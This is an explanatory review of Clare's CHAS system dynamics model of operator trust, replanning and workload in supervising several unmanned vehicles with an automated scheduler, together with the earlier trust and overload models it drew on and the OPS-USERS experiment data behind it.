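# System dynamics models of operator trust and replanning in the supervision of multiple unmanned vehicles

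## The scheduling task, the operator and the modelling method

When one person supervises several unmanned vehicles, an algorithm usually works out which vehicle does which task and when. The person watches the result and steps in when it looks wrong. How often they step in depends partly on how much they trust the algorithm. Stepping in changes how the mission goes and takes up their time, and both affect what they do next.

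A few computer simulations model this whole feedback loop second by second, using a method called system dynamics. The main one is the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model, which Clare built at MIT's Humans and Automation Laboratory and described in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013). At the time, most unmanned vehicles needed several operators each, and the US Department of Defense wanted one operator to be able to run many vehicles. Testing an interface or a training scheme for such a job requires real people to run many missions, which is slow and expensive, so Clare wanted designers to be able to try a change on a simulation first.

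The usefulness of system dynamics models of operator trust and replanning depends on how well their simulations match what real operators did, and in particular whether they match the decisions to ask for a new schedule or only the resulting mission performance. It also depends on whether a designer can use the simulations to choose changes to interfaces and training that nobody has tried yet.

### What the operator sees and does

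The CHAS model represents people using a simulator called the Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (OPS-USERS), where "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any kind. One operator in a mock command centre supervises four vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat, and an armed fixed-wing aircraft. The boat and the two unarmed aircraft search an area of land and water for tanks and boats, which move slowly and start out hidden. When a vehicle detects a target, the operator looks at the sensor information, labels the target hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a priority. The vehicles then track hostile targets until the operator approves a missile launch. Only the operator can label targets and approve launches. During the mission, the operator also receives intelligence, questions from the command centre and new rules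 of engagement through a chat window. These rules may forbid destroying targets in one phase of the mission and require it in the next.

The automated scheduler is an algorithm that assigns tasks to the vehicles by auction and proposes new schedules to the operator. Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe the steps in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Each vehicle carries its own planning software, which picks the set of tasks that would earn the vehicle the highest score. The vehicle's bid on each task is the amount by which the task would improve its plan. Neighbouring vehicles then exchange bids, and the highest bidder keeps the task. The vehicles repeat these steps until no two claim the same task. A helicopter that will pass close to a bay anyway gains more from a task there than an aircraft on the far side of the map, so it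 outbids the aircraft. The method is decentralized, meaning that no single computer plans for the whole fleet. It adapts quickly and keeps working if the link to the ground is lost, but it does not guarantee the best possible schedule.

The operator's main screen is a map that shows the vehicles, the known targets, a timeline and shading over ground that still needs searching. An operator who thinks the vehicles are neglecting an area can create a search task by marking a point there on the map. The task enters the auction with all the others instead of going to a particular vehicle, and it may go unassigned if the vehicles are already busy.

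To get a new task into the schedule, the operator has to replan by requesting a new schedule, which they then accept or reject. The software encourages replanning by displaying a notice after every new search task. When the scheduler finds a plan that scores at least 5% better than the current one, the replan button turns green and flashes, and an alert sounds. Operators can also press the button at any other time.

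Pressing it opens the schedule comparison screen, which shows three shapes side by side. The grey shape represents the current schedule, the green one the scheduler's proposal, and the blue one a working copy that the operator can alter. Each shape shows roughly how much ground the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule includes. If the proposal omits a task that the operator cares about, the operator can drag it into the centre of the screen. The scheduler then tries to build a plan that includes it, and the blue shape changes to show any resulting loss of search area or other tasks. Some versions also let the operator change what the scheduler optimises, for example to favour area coverage over target tracking. Finally, the operator accepts the blue schedule or cancels and keeps the grey one.

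The operator sets goals, such as where to search or which tasks to include, and the vehicles allocate the work among themselves. The operator cannot steer the vehicles by hand or leave the whole mission to the software. In many older laboratory studies of trust in automation, people chose between automatic and manual control, so a loss of trust showed up as a switch to manual. An OPS-USERS operator who loses trust in the scheduler still has to use it.

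### Why trust matters here

The scheduler is good at dividing up tasks but weaker at planning searches, because it can leave remote parts of the map unsearched for too long. Clare estimated the effect of this weakness using an "obedient" operator, who agreed to every schedule the software proposed and placed no search tasks, but still identified targets and approved strikes. The vehicles covered 56.2% of the map. The average operator in an experiment under the same conditions reached 61.7%, about a tenth more. The obedient figure comes from a single mission, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but earlier work on the same scheduler also found that human guidance improved its search.

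An operator who trusts such a scheduler completely will leave its errors uncorrected, while one who trusts it too little takes time from other tasks to rework schedules that were good enough. Clare cites previous experiments in which very frequent replanning raised workload and lowered performance.

The model uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review that draws on research into trust between people as well as trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is the person's behaviour, meaning what they let the automation do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the automation can do, distrust when trust falls short of it, and calibration when the two match. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal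 Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour matters for OPS-USERS because the simulator's logs record only behaviour. Reliance also depends on other things, such as workload, self-confidence and whether the operator has time to act. An operator with no trust in the scheduler may place few search tasks because chat messages and new targets keep arriving. Replans are even harder to interpret. The obedient operator accepted proposal after proposal out of complete trust, while another operator may replan because the current schedule looks poor. A search task is a clearer sign of doubt because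 it adds something the scheduler had not planned, though the command centre sometimes asked for search tasks over chat.

The model measures workload as utilization, the share of mission time in which the operator is busy with a task such as replanning, labelling a target or answering a message. An operator who is busy for nine minutes of a twenty-minute mission has a utilization of 45%. This measure treats every busy second as equally demanding and counts watching the map as no work. Clare calls both assumptions dubious but accepts them because utilization had proved a useful stand-in for mental workload in earlier studies.

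### System dynamics from the beginning

System dynamics represents a system as quantities that accumulate, the rates at which they change, and the loops that connect them. Its ideas come from feedback control engineering, and people have used it to study businesses, economies and epidemics.

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. The water in a bathtub is a stock, with flows through the tap and the drain. Sterman (2002) reports in *All models are wrong* that people handle this idea badly. He showed graduate students at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Ninety-four per cent could read off when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 42% could say when the store was fullest. The crowd keeps growing until more people leave each minute than enter, even if arrivals are already slowing.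 In OPS-USERS, the area the vehicles have already searched is a stock, and the rate at which they cover new ground is the flow into it.

A computer runs such a model by repeating one small sum. If Δt is a short step of time, then

new stock = old stock + Δt × (inflow − outflow).

The flows may themselves depend on the stocks, so the program works them out afresh at every step.

People do not notice or believe things at once, so a model of an operator also needs delays. The simplest is first-order smoothing, in which a quantity moves towards a target at a speed proportional to the remaining gap:

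rate of change = (target − current value) / τ.

The constant τ (tau) sets how slow the response is. Suppose an operator's trust is 80% when something happens that would justify only 40%, and τ is 60 seconds. Trust starts to fall by about two-thirds of a percentage point per second, and the fall slows as the gap closes. Trust is near 55% after one minute, 45% after two and 42% after three. With a τ of ten minutes, it would still be above 76% after the first minute. Modellers can also pass a signal through several smooths in a row, so that the response barely moves at first and then catches up.

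Feedback occurs when a change in one quantity passes through a chain of causes and affects that quantity again. Tracing the effect of a small increase round the loop shows which type of loop it is. If the effect pushes the quantity back down, the loop is balancing. A person adjusting a cold shower is part of a balancing loop, because they turn the tap towards hot and stop when the water warms. If the pipes delay the change, the person keeps turning while nothing seems to happen, and then gets scalded. If the effect pushes the quantity further up, the loop is reinforcing. For example, a larger savings balance earns more interest, which enlarges the balance. Reinforcing loops can also make a situation steadily worse, as when interest is added to an unpaid debt.

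The CHAS model joins three loops, concerning trust, expectations and overload. Clare gives several reasons for using system dynamics. Human performance is nonlinear, so an extra task has little effect on a half-idle operator but may overload one who is already struggling. Delays in noticing how the vehicles are doing affect both trust and the decision to intervene, and system dynamics handles delays and feedback easily. It also lets a modeller include a variable like trust, which has no natural unit, alongside things that a computer can count.

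The model represents trust as a number from 0 to 100%, and the modeller has to set its starting value and how fast it changes. The experiment behind the model had not measured trust directly, so Clare adjusted those values until the simulation resembled the data.

### What a good fit can prove

R² is the usual measure of how closely a model's output resembles the data. It is the share of the variation in the data that the output accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In its common form, R² is the squared correlation between output and data, which ignores any constant offset, so a simulated curve that runs parallel to the real one but well below it can still have an R² of 1.

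The CHAS model's simulated area coverage, the percentage of the map searched at least once, has an R² of 0.977 against the average of all missions in the experiment from which Clare built the model. Yet about 63% of the remaining squared error is bias, the difference between the average of the simulated curve and the average of the real one. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, had argued thirty years earlier that R² is the wrong statistic for models of this type. He also considered agreement with past data a necessary but weak test, because a determined modeller can fit any set of data as closely as they like.

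Area coverage is especially easy to fit because it can only rise and must flatten out as unsearched ground becomes scarce. When Clare simulated the obedient operator's mission with the human contribution set to zero, so that trust and interventions could not affect the result, the coverage curve still matched with an R² of 0.99. A high score on coverage is therefore poor evidence that the model represents trust correctly. Replans and search tasks are a much harder test because they rise and fall during a mission and depend on the operator's decisions.

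## Earlier models of trust and overload that supplied its parts

In the CHAS model, the operator's trust follows the vehicles' performance with a delay, and the operator becomes less useful when overloaded. The delay comes from experiments on a simulated pasteurization plant in the early 1990s and from a 2006 simulation that built on them. The treatment of overload comes from a 2002 model of how small interruptions can add up to a disaster.

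### Trust in a faulty pump

John Lee and Neville Moray published the first of the plant experiments in 1992. The plant had two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could control automatically or manually. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the procedure. Each person completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. A pump stopped responding accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. One fault lasted one trial and the other affected every trial of a day, according to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024). Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed.

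Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts the equation to fighter pilots, give its coefficients:

trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.296 × fault(t−1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.013 × performance(t−1)

t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one. Trust runs from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage of the best possible. Fault is 0 when the pump works, and otherwise 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15, 20, 30 and 35% respectively.

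The first term gives trust inertia, because 57% of any departure from the usual level carries over to the next trial. If the plant runs steadily at 80% performance, trust settles at about 9.1. If the largest fault then occurs for one trial and performance stays at 80%, trust drops to 6.2, then recovers to 8.6 on the next trial and 8.8 on the one after. If the fault persists, trust instead falls to 5.6 and 5.4 on the next two trials and levels out near 5. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding still earlier trials to the equation had not improved the fit.

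The equation also makes trust easier to lose than to gain. The fault in this example lowers trust by about three points at once, and performance would have to jump by nearly 48 percentage points to restore it as quickly. Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance when they gave 75 people a 40-trial picture-recognition test with an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did.

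CHAS adopted the delayed link between trust and performance but has no separate term for faults. This suits OPS-USERS, where the scheduler's search plans are always imperfect but the scheduler does not break down as a pump does. CHAS also has only one trust time constant, so its simulated operator gains and loses trust at the same rate.

Lee and Moray's instructions may have led participants to tie their trust ratings more closely to performance than they otherwise would have. Dekarske and colleagues point out that the instructions told participants to assess the plant's performance by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it.

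### Trust set against self-confidence

An operator who doubts a pump's automatic controller may still use it if they doubt their own skill more. Lee (1992) tested this idea in the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which shares its title with a 1994 article by Lee and Moray. Operators of the same kind of plant rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. They tended to choose automatic control when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher.

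A time-series model with trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the three automatic controllers, not in their trust ratings. The model also fit another experiment with different faults, and the personal biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation. In a further experiment, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted, so distrust took up attention even when they left the automation running.

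CHAS leaves out self-confidence. An OPS-USERS operator cannot switch to manual control, so there is no direct equivalent of the choice that Lee studied. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* notes that a small body of research suggests trust combined with self-confidence drives the decision when people can turn automation on and off. For automation that is always present, as in OPS-USERS, it lists trust, accuracy, task difficulty and experience as the factors, which supports the omission. Even so, an operator who places a search task is relying on their own judgement over the scheduler's, and two operators with equal trust could differ in how willing they are to do that, which CHAS would have to represent as a difference in trust.

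### How delayed trust produces sticky switching

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) turned these findings into a simulation of an operator who repeatedly chooses between automatic and manual control. They started from decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's preference for one option builds up until it crosses a threshold and the person acts. They extended it to a series of choices, each of which affects what the operator sees next.

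The simulated operator first forms a belief, B, about how capable the automation is. While the operator can see how the automation is doing, the belief moves towards the true capability, C:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

Here n counts the steps of the simulation, and b₁ is 1 for a perfectly clear display and larger for a poorer one. While the operator cannot see the automation's performance, the belief drifts back towards its starting value at a rate of 1/b₀ per step. Trust, T, then follows belief:

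T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + noise

Self-confidence, SC, follows the operator's belief about their own manual skill in the same way. The operator's preference for automation is

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n).

The operator switches to manual control when P falls below −θ and back to automatic control when it rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in their current mode.

This example of how this delays switching uses Gao and Lee's values for an operator with an informative display (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27), leaves out the noise, and holds self-confidence at 0.7. The automation starts with a capability of 1, and the operator knows this and fully trusts it. A fault then cuts its capability to 0.2. Manual control is now better, but trust takes two steps to fall below self-confidence, and the operator does not switch until the fourth step. If the fault clears at that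 moment, the operator stays in manual control for another seven steps. The return takes longer because the repaired automation is only 0.3 better than manual control, whereas the faulty automation was 0.5 worse, so preference reaches the threshold more slowly.

This assumes that the operator can watch the automation while using manual control. An operator who cannot watch it cannot see that it has recovered. With Gao and Lee's b₀ of 50, the operator in the example would then need about 160 steps to return to it, although noise in the full model could bring them back sooner. Gao and Lee suggest that whether operators can watch the automation during manual control may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments but not in Lee and Moray's, where operators could judge a pump's automatic control only by using it. An OPS-USERS operator always has the scheduler running and can watch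 the map, so the distinction is unnecessary in CHAS.

Gao and Lee tested the simulation against an experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials. Some heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. Faults grew over ten trials, in automatic control on one day and in manual control on another. Across the four combinations of sound and fault order, the simulation accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between the two modes. Gao and Lee had chosen parameter values partly by fitting them to the same data, so the percentages do not show how well the model would predict a new experiment.

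They also varied one parameter at a time for operators who heard the informative sounds and met the manual faults first. The original fit for this group was 79%. Setting s to 1, which removes the inertia from trust itself, lowered the fit only to 77%. With no threshold, simulated operators switched back and forth within trials, which real operators seldom did, and the fit fell to 6%. With a threshold of 0.7, simulated operators never changed their first choice, and the fit was 4%. In these data, the threshold therefore mattered far more than the inertia of trust, although beliefs still lagged behind events when s was 1.

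*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013), which presents the search-and-rescue relative of CHAS, cites Gao and Lee's model as the source of its trust loop. (Its first author is Fei Gao, while the 2006 paper is by Ji Gao.) In CHAS, as in Gao and Lee's model, the operator perceives performance, trust follows with a delay, and trust affects how often the operator steps in. CHAS leaves out self-confidence and the threshold. Operators in OPS-USERS place search tasks one at a time, so a gradual change in how often they do this makes more sense than a jump between two modes. But the good fit of Gao and Lee's model depended heavily on the threshold, so it lends CHAS little support.

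### How much inertia trust has

The inertia parameters in the two models run in opposite directions. In Gao and Lee's equation, a larger s means *less* inertia, because new information counts for more. CHAS and the search-and-rescue model use a trust time constant, τ, and a larger τ means *more* inertia. When the simulation step Δt is short compared with τ, the two are related by

s ≈ Δt / τ,

so doubling the time constant halves s. Gao and Lee invite confusion by writing that s "defines the time constant", although they make clear in the next sentence that a larger s lowers inertia.

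The best evidence for inertia comes from people's ratings of trust. Lee found that the effects of both brief and lasting faults spread over several trials. Gao and Lee report that in See's experiment, trust had less inertia when the automation failed if operators heard informative sounds. Some of the apparent inertia in trust may therefore be a delay in noticing what the automation is doing. CHAS has separate delays for noticing performance and for adjusting trust, but a rating taken after both delays cannot show how long each lasted.

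The ratings are also a poor guide to how trust changes within a mission, because Lee and Moray's operators gave one rating per trial, while CHAS recalculates trust many times a minute. The 57% carry-over per trial would correspond to a time constant of about seven minutes if their trials were as long as See's. This is a rough indication of scale at best, because the task and the kind of automation were different.

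### Interruptions, stress and collapse

In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) asked how a series of ordinary problems could overwhelm a competent crew. One of their cases was the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A bomb attack at another airport had diverted two Boeing 747s to Tenerife. The KLM crew then faced duty-time limits, narrow runways, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages, none very unusual alone. The captain eventually began to take off without clearance while the other aircraft was still on the runway. Repenning later served on Clare's thesis committee and advised on the system dynamics.

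In Rudolph and Repenning's model, interruptions arrive and wait in a stock until someone resolves them. An interruption handled wrongly stays in the stock. The size of this backlog determines how fast people need to work, and stress is that speed compared with their normal one:

desired resolution rate = interruptions pending / desired resolution time

stress = desired resolution rate / normal resolution rate

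The normal rate is 10 interruptions a minute, and the crew wants to clear the backlog in one minute. Ten pending interruptions therefore give a stress of 1, and twenty give a stress of 2. The rate at which people actually resolve interruptions is

net resolution rate = normal resolution rate × f(stress),

where f is an inverted U. A little stress speeds people up, and too much makes them slower and more prone to error. Psychologists call this curve the Yerkes–Dodson law.

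Rudolph and Repenning split the curve at its peak and drew each side as a separate feedback loop. On the rising side, a larger backlog raises stress, which makes people work faster and shrinks the backlog, so the loop is balancing. On the falling side, the added stress makes people resolve fewer interruptions, so the backlog grows further and the loop is reinforcing. The split leaves the mathematics unchanged but makes it easier to see why the same crew can cope well for a while and then fail suddenly.

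They demonstrated the change with two simulations that began in balance, with interruptions arriving as fast as the crew resolved them. In the first, they raised the arrival rate by 100% for one minute. The backlog jumped, the crew sped up, and everything soon returned to normal. In the second, they raised the arrival rate by 120% for one minute. The crew sped up at first, but the backlog pushed them over the peak of the curve. By about the seventh minute, they were resolving interruptions more slowly than they arrived, and the backlog grew out of control even though the arrival rate had long since returned to its original level.

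The tipping point lies on the falling side of the curve, where the resolution rate equals the arrival rate. If the backlog is slightly smaller, the crew resolves interruptions faster than they arrive and recovers, but if it is slightly larger, the crew resolves them more slowly than they arrive and gets further behind.

Rudolph and Repenning built the model to develop a theory, using case studies and earlier psychological research, and did not fit it to measurements of a real crew. The curve at its centre is also disputed. It comes from experiments in which mice in a maze were given electric shocks, and critics doubt that the results apply to all the human situations where people have used them. Rudolph and Repenning reply that the evidence is better for tasks done under time pressure within minutes or hours. An OPS-USERS mission is a task of this kind.

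CHAS follows earlier models in representing the harm from overload as a separate effect. The search-and-rescue model has a simple version of this structure, in which more interventions increase the human value added and a separate overload effect reduces it. Gao and colleagues keep the overload effect almost flat until workload reaches 70%, a level that earlier studies had linked to worse performance. Above that level, the effect reduces the operator's contribution. Performance therefore rises at first because operators intervene more, whereas in Rudolph and Repenning's model it rises because stress makes people work faster.

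CHAS did not carry over the backlog, although an OPS-USERS operator can fall behind on chat messages and unlabelled targets much as the KLM crew fell behind on radio messages. It measures workload as utilization, which counts the time spent on tasks but not the tasks still waiting. Utilization can therefore be 100% whether an operator has two messages left to answer or twenty.

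## What sixty simulated missions suggested about trust

The delays and the overload effect in CHAS came from earlier models, but Clare still needed to know what OPS-USERS operators do differently when a mission goes well. The evidence came from an experiment that Clare and colleagues had run, without asking anyone about trust, to test whether operators do better when they can change what the scheduler optimises.

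### The missions

Clare's (2010) master's thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, describes the procedure. The 30 operators, mostly MIT students, had an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. Each followed a tutorial, practised for fifteen minutes, passed a short test and then ran two 20-minute missions, each with ten hidden targets. They earned $10 an hour, and the best performer received a $100 gift card.

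Ten operators used a scheduler with fixed priorities. Another ten could choose one of five priorities at a time, such as area coverage or target tracking, and the last ten could choose any combination. Each operator completed two missions, one with constant rules of engagement and one in which the rules changed every five minutes.

Clare pooled all 60 missions for CHAS. This is reasonable for area coverage, which averaged between 59.5% and 64.3% in the six combinations of scheduler and mission type and did not differ significantly between them. Pooling is riskier for replanning, because operators spent significantly longer on the schedule comparison screen when the rules kept changing.

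The simulator logged coverage and targets found once a minute, and operators' actions in ten two-minute intervals per mission. Average utilization fell from about 60% at the start to 30% at the end, mainly because most new targets and chat messages arrived early. Operators also questioned the scheduler more as the mission went on, trying to force a particular task into 17% of its proposals at the start and about a third after five minutes.

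### What went with high coverage

To find out what separated good missions from bad ones, Clare grouped them by final area coverage. One algorithm started with each mission in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. The results suggested that three groups described the data well. A second algorithm then assigned each mission to the group with the closest average, which gave 11 missions with high coverage, 23 with medium coverage and 26 with low coverage. Clare compared only the high and low groups.

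The high missions covered 76.6% of the map on average, compared with 61.7% across all 60 missions. Their operators placed 4.42 search tasks every two minutes, compared with 2.38 in the low missions, or about 44 and 24 over a whole mission. They also replanned more often and spent less time on each plan, but were not significantly busier overall.

Clare then sorted the missions by the number of targets found, which gave 14 high missions and 13 low ones. The table shows the p-values for both comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were really alike, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

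| Measure | Sorted by coverage | Sorted by targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Search tasks placed | below 0.001 | 0.504 |
| Replans | 0.003 | 0.764 |
| Time spent on each plan | 0.022 | 0.541 |
| Trying to force a task into a plan | 0.062 | 0.791 |
| Changing the scheduler's priorities | 0.759 | 0.107 |
| Utilization | 0.125 | 0.026 |

None of the operators' actions differed between missions in which they found many targets and missions in which they found few. Operators also did not find significantly more targets in high-coverage missions than in low-coverage ones (p = 0.587). On average they found between 72% and 91% of the ten targets, depending on the scheduler and mission type, which left little room for a difference.

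Clare built the model around coverage because it changes smoothly, operators can see it on the map, and earlier work had shown that people can improve it. But operators often had orders to prioritize something else. In missions with fixed rules, they were told to track every target they found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other missions, coverage was the top priority for only the first five minutes. An operator who concentrated on tracking, as ordered, could therefore end up among the low performers.

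The differences in search tasks and replans are fairly strong statistically, but the test assumed that a different person ran each of the 37 missions. Each operator ran two missions, so as few as six people could have produced the 11 high ones.

After each mission, operators also rated their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans from 1 to 5. Operators were less satisfied in the high-coverage missions than in the low-coverage ones (p = 0.007). When Clare included the middle group, coverage still fell as satisfaction rose, but the relationship was no longer significant (p = 0.064). This second test ignores the order of the ratings, so it can miss a steady trend. Even so, the relationship looks weaker across all the missions than between the two extremes.

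### From correlations to a hypothesis

Clare next looked for relationships across the missions that the model should include, and used three correlations as links:

- Operators who were more satisfied with the scheduler's plans placed fewer search tasks (−0.394).
- Operators who placed more search tasks also replanned more (0.567).
- Missions with more search tasks had higher coverage (0.446).

Squaring these correlations to get R² shows that satisfaction and search tasks share about 16% of their variation, which leaves most of the difference between operators unexplained. Search tasks and coverage share about 20%.

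The correlation between search tasks and replans is the largest, but it arises partly because the software notifies operators after they add search tasks. CHAS treats replanning as a consequence of placing search tasks, so it does not separately explain why an operator might request a new schedule without adding anything. The correlation leaves about two-thirds of the variation in replanning unexplained.

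Based on these results, Clare proposed that high performers reached an appropriate level of trust earlier in the mission than low performers. That level was fairly low because the scheduler plans searches imperfectly. System dynamics modellers call such a proposal a dynamic hypothesis, a theory that explains a system's behaviour over time by its own feedback loops. Clare compared trust to anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from an initial guess and revise it as they learn more. An operator could reach the right level of trust sooner by starting closer to it or by adjusting faster, for example with the help of a better display.

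The 60 missions support the "lower" part of this hypothesis better than the "earlier" part. Operators rated their satisfaction only at the end of each mission, so the ratings cannot show when anyone's opinion changed. The logged actions could have shown a difference in timing, but Clare found no significant change during the mission in the gap between high and low performers, for either replans (p = 0.140) or search tasks (p = 0.236). High performers may simply have intervened more throughout.

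### The three loops

Clare turned the hypothesis into three connected feedback loops. All three run through the perceived performance gap, which is the percentage by which perceived performance falls short of expected performance. The simulator divides the map into 4,150 cells. If an operator expects the vehicles to search four new cells a second and thinks they are searching three, the gap is 25%.

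The trust-in-automation loop is balancing. Suppose the vehicles start covering new ground more slowly because they keep returning to places they have already searched. After a delay, the operator notices, and the gap widens. The operator judges the scheduler to be less capable, and trust gradually falls. The operator then places more search tasks and replans more often, which sends the vehicles to neglected parts of the map and speeds up the search again. This assumes that intervening helps. Clare based the assumption on earlier experiments with the same simulator, in which a moderate rate of intervention gave better results than a low one.

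The expectations adjustment loop is reinforcing. The same slowdown also lowers what the operator expects, though more slowly. If the expectation drops from 4 cells a second to 3.2 while perceived performance stays at 3, the gap shrinks from 25% to about 6%. Trust recovers as the operator gets used to the poor search, so the operator places fewer search tasks and the vehicles cover ground even more slowly. The loop can also keep performance high, because after a good spell the operator expects more and intervenes more.

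The cognitive overload loop is also reinforcing, but it has almost no effect until utilization reaches about 70%. If the slowdown happens when utilization is already above that level, trust falls as before, and the operator tries to place more search tasks and replan more often. The extra work makes each intervention less effective, so the vehicles cover new ground even more slowly. The gap widens, trust drops again, and the operator works even harder. The trust loop would normally correct the slowdown, but here the overload loop can outweigh it.

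The 60 missions offer little evidence about overload. Average utilization was between 38.5% and 45.8% across the six combinations of scheduler and mission type, well below the level at which the loop takes effect.

### Satisfaction as a stand-in for trust

Clare justified using satisfaction in place of trust by noting that Lee and See define trust partly by whether the automation will help people achieve their goals. But trust in their sense is an expectation about an uncertain future, whereas the survey asked operators to judge plans they had already seen. An operator could be satisfied with those plans and still not rely on the scheduler in a harder mission.

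The rating scale is also a problem. Clare lists its five answers as "very unsatisfied", "unsatisfied", "satisfied", "very satisfied" and "extremely satisfied", which makes the middle answer favourable. Clare divided the ratings by five to place them on the model's trust scale, so "very unsatisfied" became 20% trust and "satisfied" became 60%. No answer could produce trust below 20%, and nobody chose the highest rating, so the data cover only 20% to 80%.

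The direction of cause is also uncertain. Poor results could lower satisfaction, since an operator whose mission goes badly may blame the scheduler. But Clare found that low performers were more satisfied, so this effect cannot explain the result and may have hidden part of it.

A more serious possibility is that placing search tasks lowers satisfaction. The vehicles can do only so many tasks at once, so an operator who places 44 will probably see more of them go unassigned than one who places 24. One operator complained that the scheduler left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle, and 53% wanted to assign vehicles to certain tasks themselves. In an early version of CHAS, unassigned tasks lowered the operator's opinion of the scheduler. Clare removed this effect to simplify the model, after finding that the fit to coverage, utilization, search tasks and replans was the same without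 it.

Cause is even harder to establish because the groups were chosen by their results. If search tasks improve coverage, the missions with the most coverage will tend to have many search tasks, whatever led the operators to place them. Some operators may have watched the map more closely, noticed more neglected areas and so been less impressed by the plans. Education may also have mattered, because in the original analysis of the experiment, Clare found that undergraduates tended to cover more ground than people with more education. Lowering an operator's trust would therefore not necessarily reproduce the behaviour of the high performers.

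In a later experiment on the same simulator, Clare asked operators to rate their trust from 1 to 7 every two minutes. Some had first read a passage meant to raise or lower their trust. Trust during missions averaged 5.54 among those who read the favourable passage and 4.46 among those who read the unfavourable one. After the mission, the two groups rated their satisfaction with the plans almost equally, at 2.69 and 2.63 out of 5. The effect of the passages may have worn off by then, since a trust questionnaire at the end of the experiment also showed no significant difference. In both cases, a satisfaction rating taken after the mission would not have revealed a difference in trust during it.

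The repeated ratings also gave more direct evidence about timing. When Clare again sorted the new missions by coverage, high performers started with fairly low trust and stayed there, while low performers started higher and fell to a similar level during the mission. The two groups' trust changed differently over time (p = 0.006), although their average trust over the whole mission did not differ significantly (p = 0.304). This fits the dynamic hypothesis much better than anything in the original 60 missions, but Clare had again chosen the groups by their results.

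## How the model computes trust, replanning and performance

CHAS turns the three feedback loops into about fifteen short equations. They link the search to what the operator notices of it, then to trust, interventions and workload, and back to the search. Vensim, a system dynamics program, recalculates them eight times per simulated second. Unless otherwise noted, the numbers below are those Clare used to simulate the average of all 60 missions.

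### How fast the vehicles cover new ground

The model divides the map's 4,150 cells into two stocks, searched and unsearched. The flow from one to the other, in cells per second, is

coverage rate = (automation search speed + human value added) × unsearched cells / 4,150.

The last factor slows the search as more of the map is searched. OPS-USERS vehicles often return to cells already visited, because targets move and the software keeps estimating where they might be. CHAS leaves out those estimates and in effect has its vehicles visit cells at random, so when 40% of the map is unsearched, only 40% of visits reach unsearched cells. Clare took this structure from models of how diseases and new products spread.

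The automation search speed is the rate the vehicles would achieve on a fresh map without human guidance. Clare estimated it from the single mission of the obedient operator, who placed no search tasks. With human value added at zero, the equation has an exact solution:

share searched after t seconds = 1 − e^(−speed × t / 4,150).

A speed of 2.9 cells per second gives 56.8% coverage after 20 minutes, close to the 56.2% that the vehicles actually covered. Every estimate of what humans contribute starts from this figure.

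Human value added is the amount by which the operator raises or lowers that speed. The operator cannot make a vehicle go faster, but can send it somewhere more useful. Clare adds human value added to the automation's speed instead of multiplying the two, so that the vehicles keep searching if the operator contributes nothing and slow down if the operator interferes.

### What the operator notices and expects

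The simulated operator's perceived performance follows the coverage rate with a delay of 150 seconds, modeled as three first-order smooths in a row. The Vensim manual page *SMOOTH3(input,delay time) 3rd order exponential SMOOTH* gives each smooth a third of the total delay and starts all three at the input's initial value. After a sudden change in the coverage rate, perceived performance moves 12% of the way to the new rate in one minute, 43% in two minutes and 86% in four. Clare chose this form because people take time to notice a change and tend to ignore brief fluctuations.

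The simulated operator perceives the coverage rate after a delay but without error. Real operators had no display of the rate and had to judge it from the shading on the map, so their estimates were probably inaccurate as well as delayed.

Expected performance drifts towards perceived performance:

change in expected performance per second = (perceived − expected) / 190.

The perceived performance gap compares the two:

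gap = (expected − perceived) / expected.

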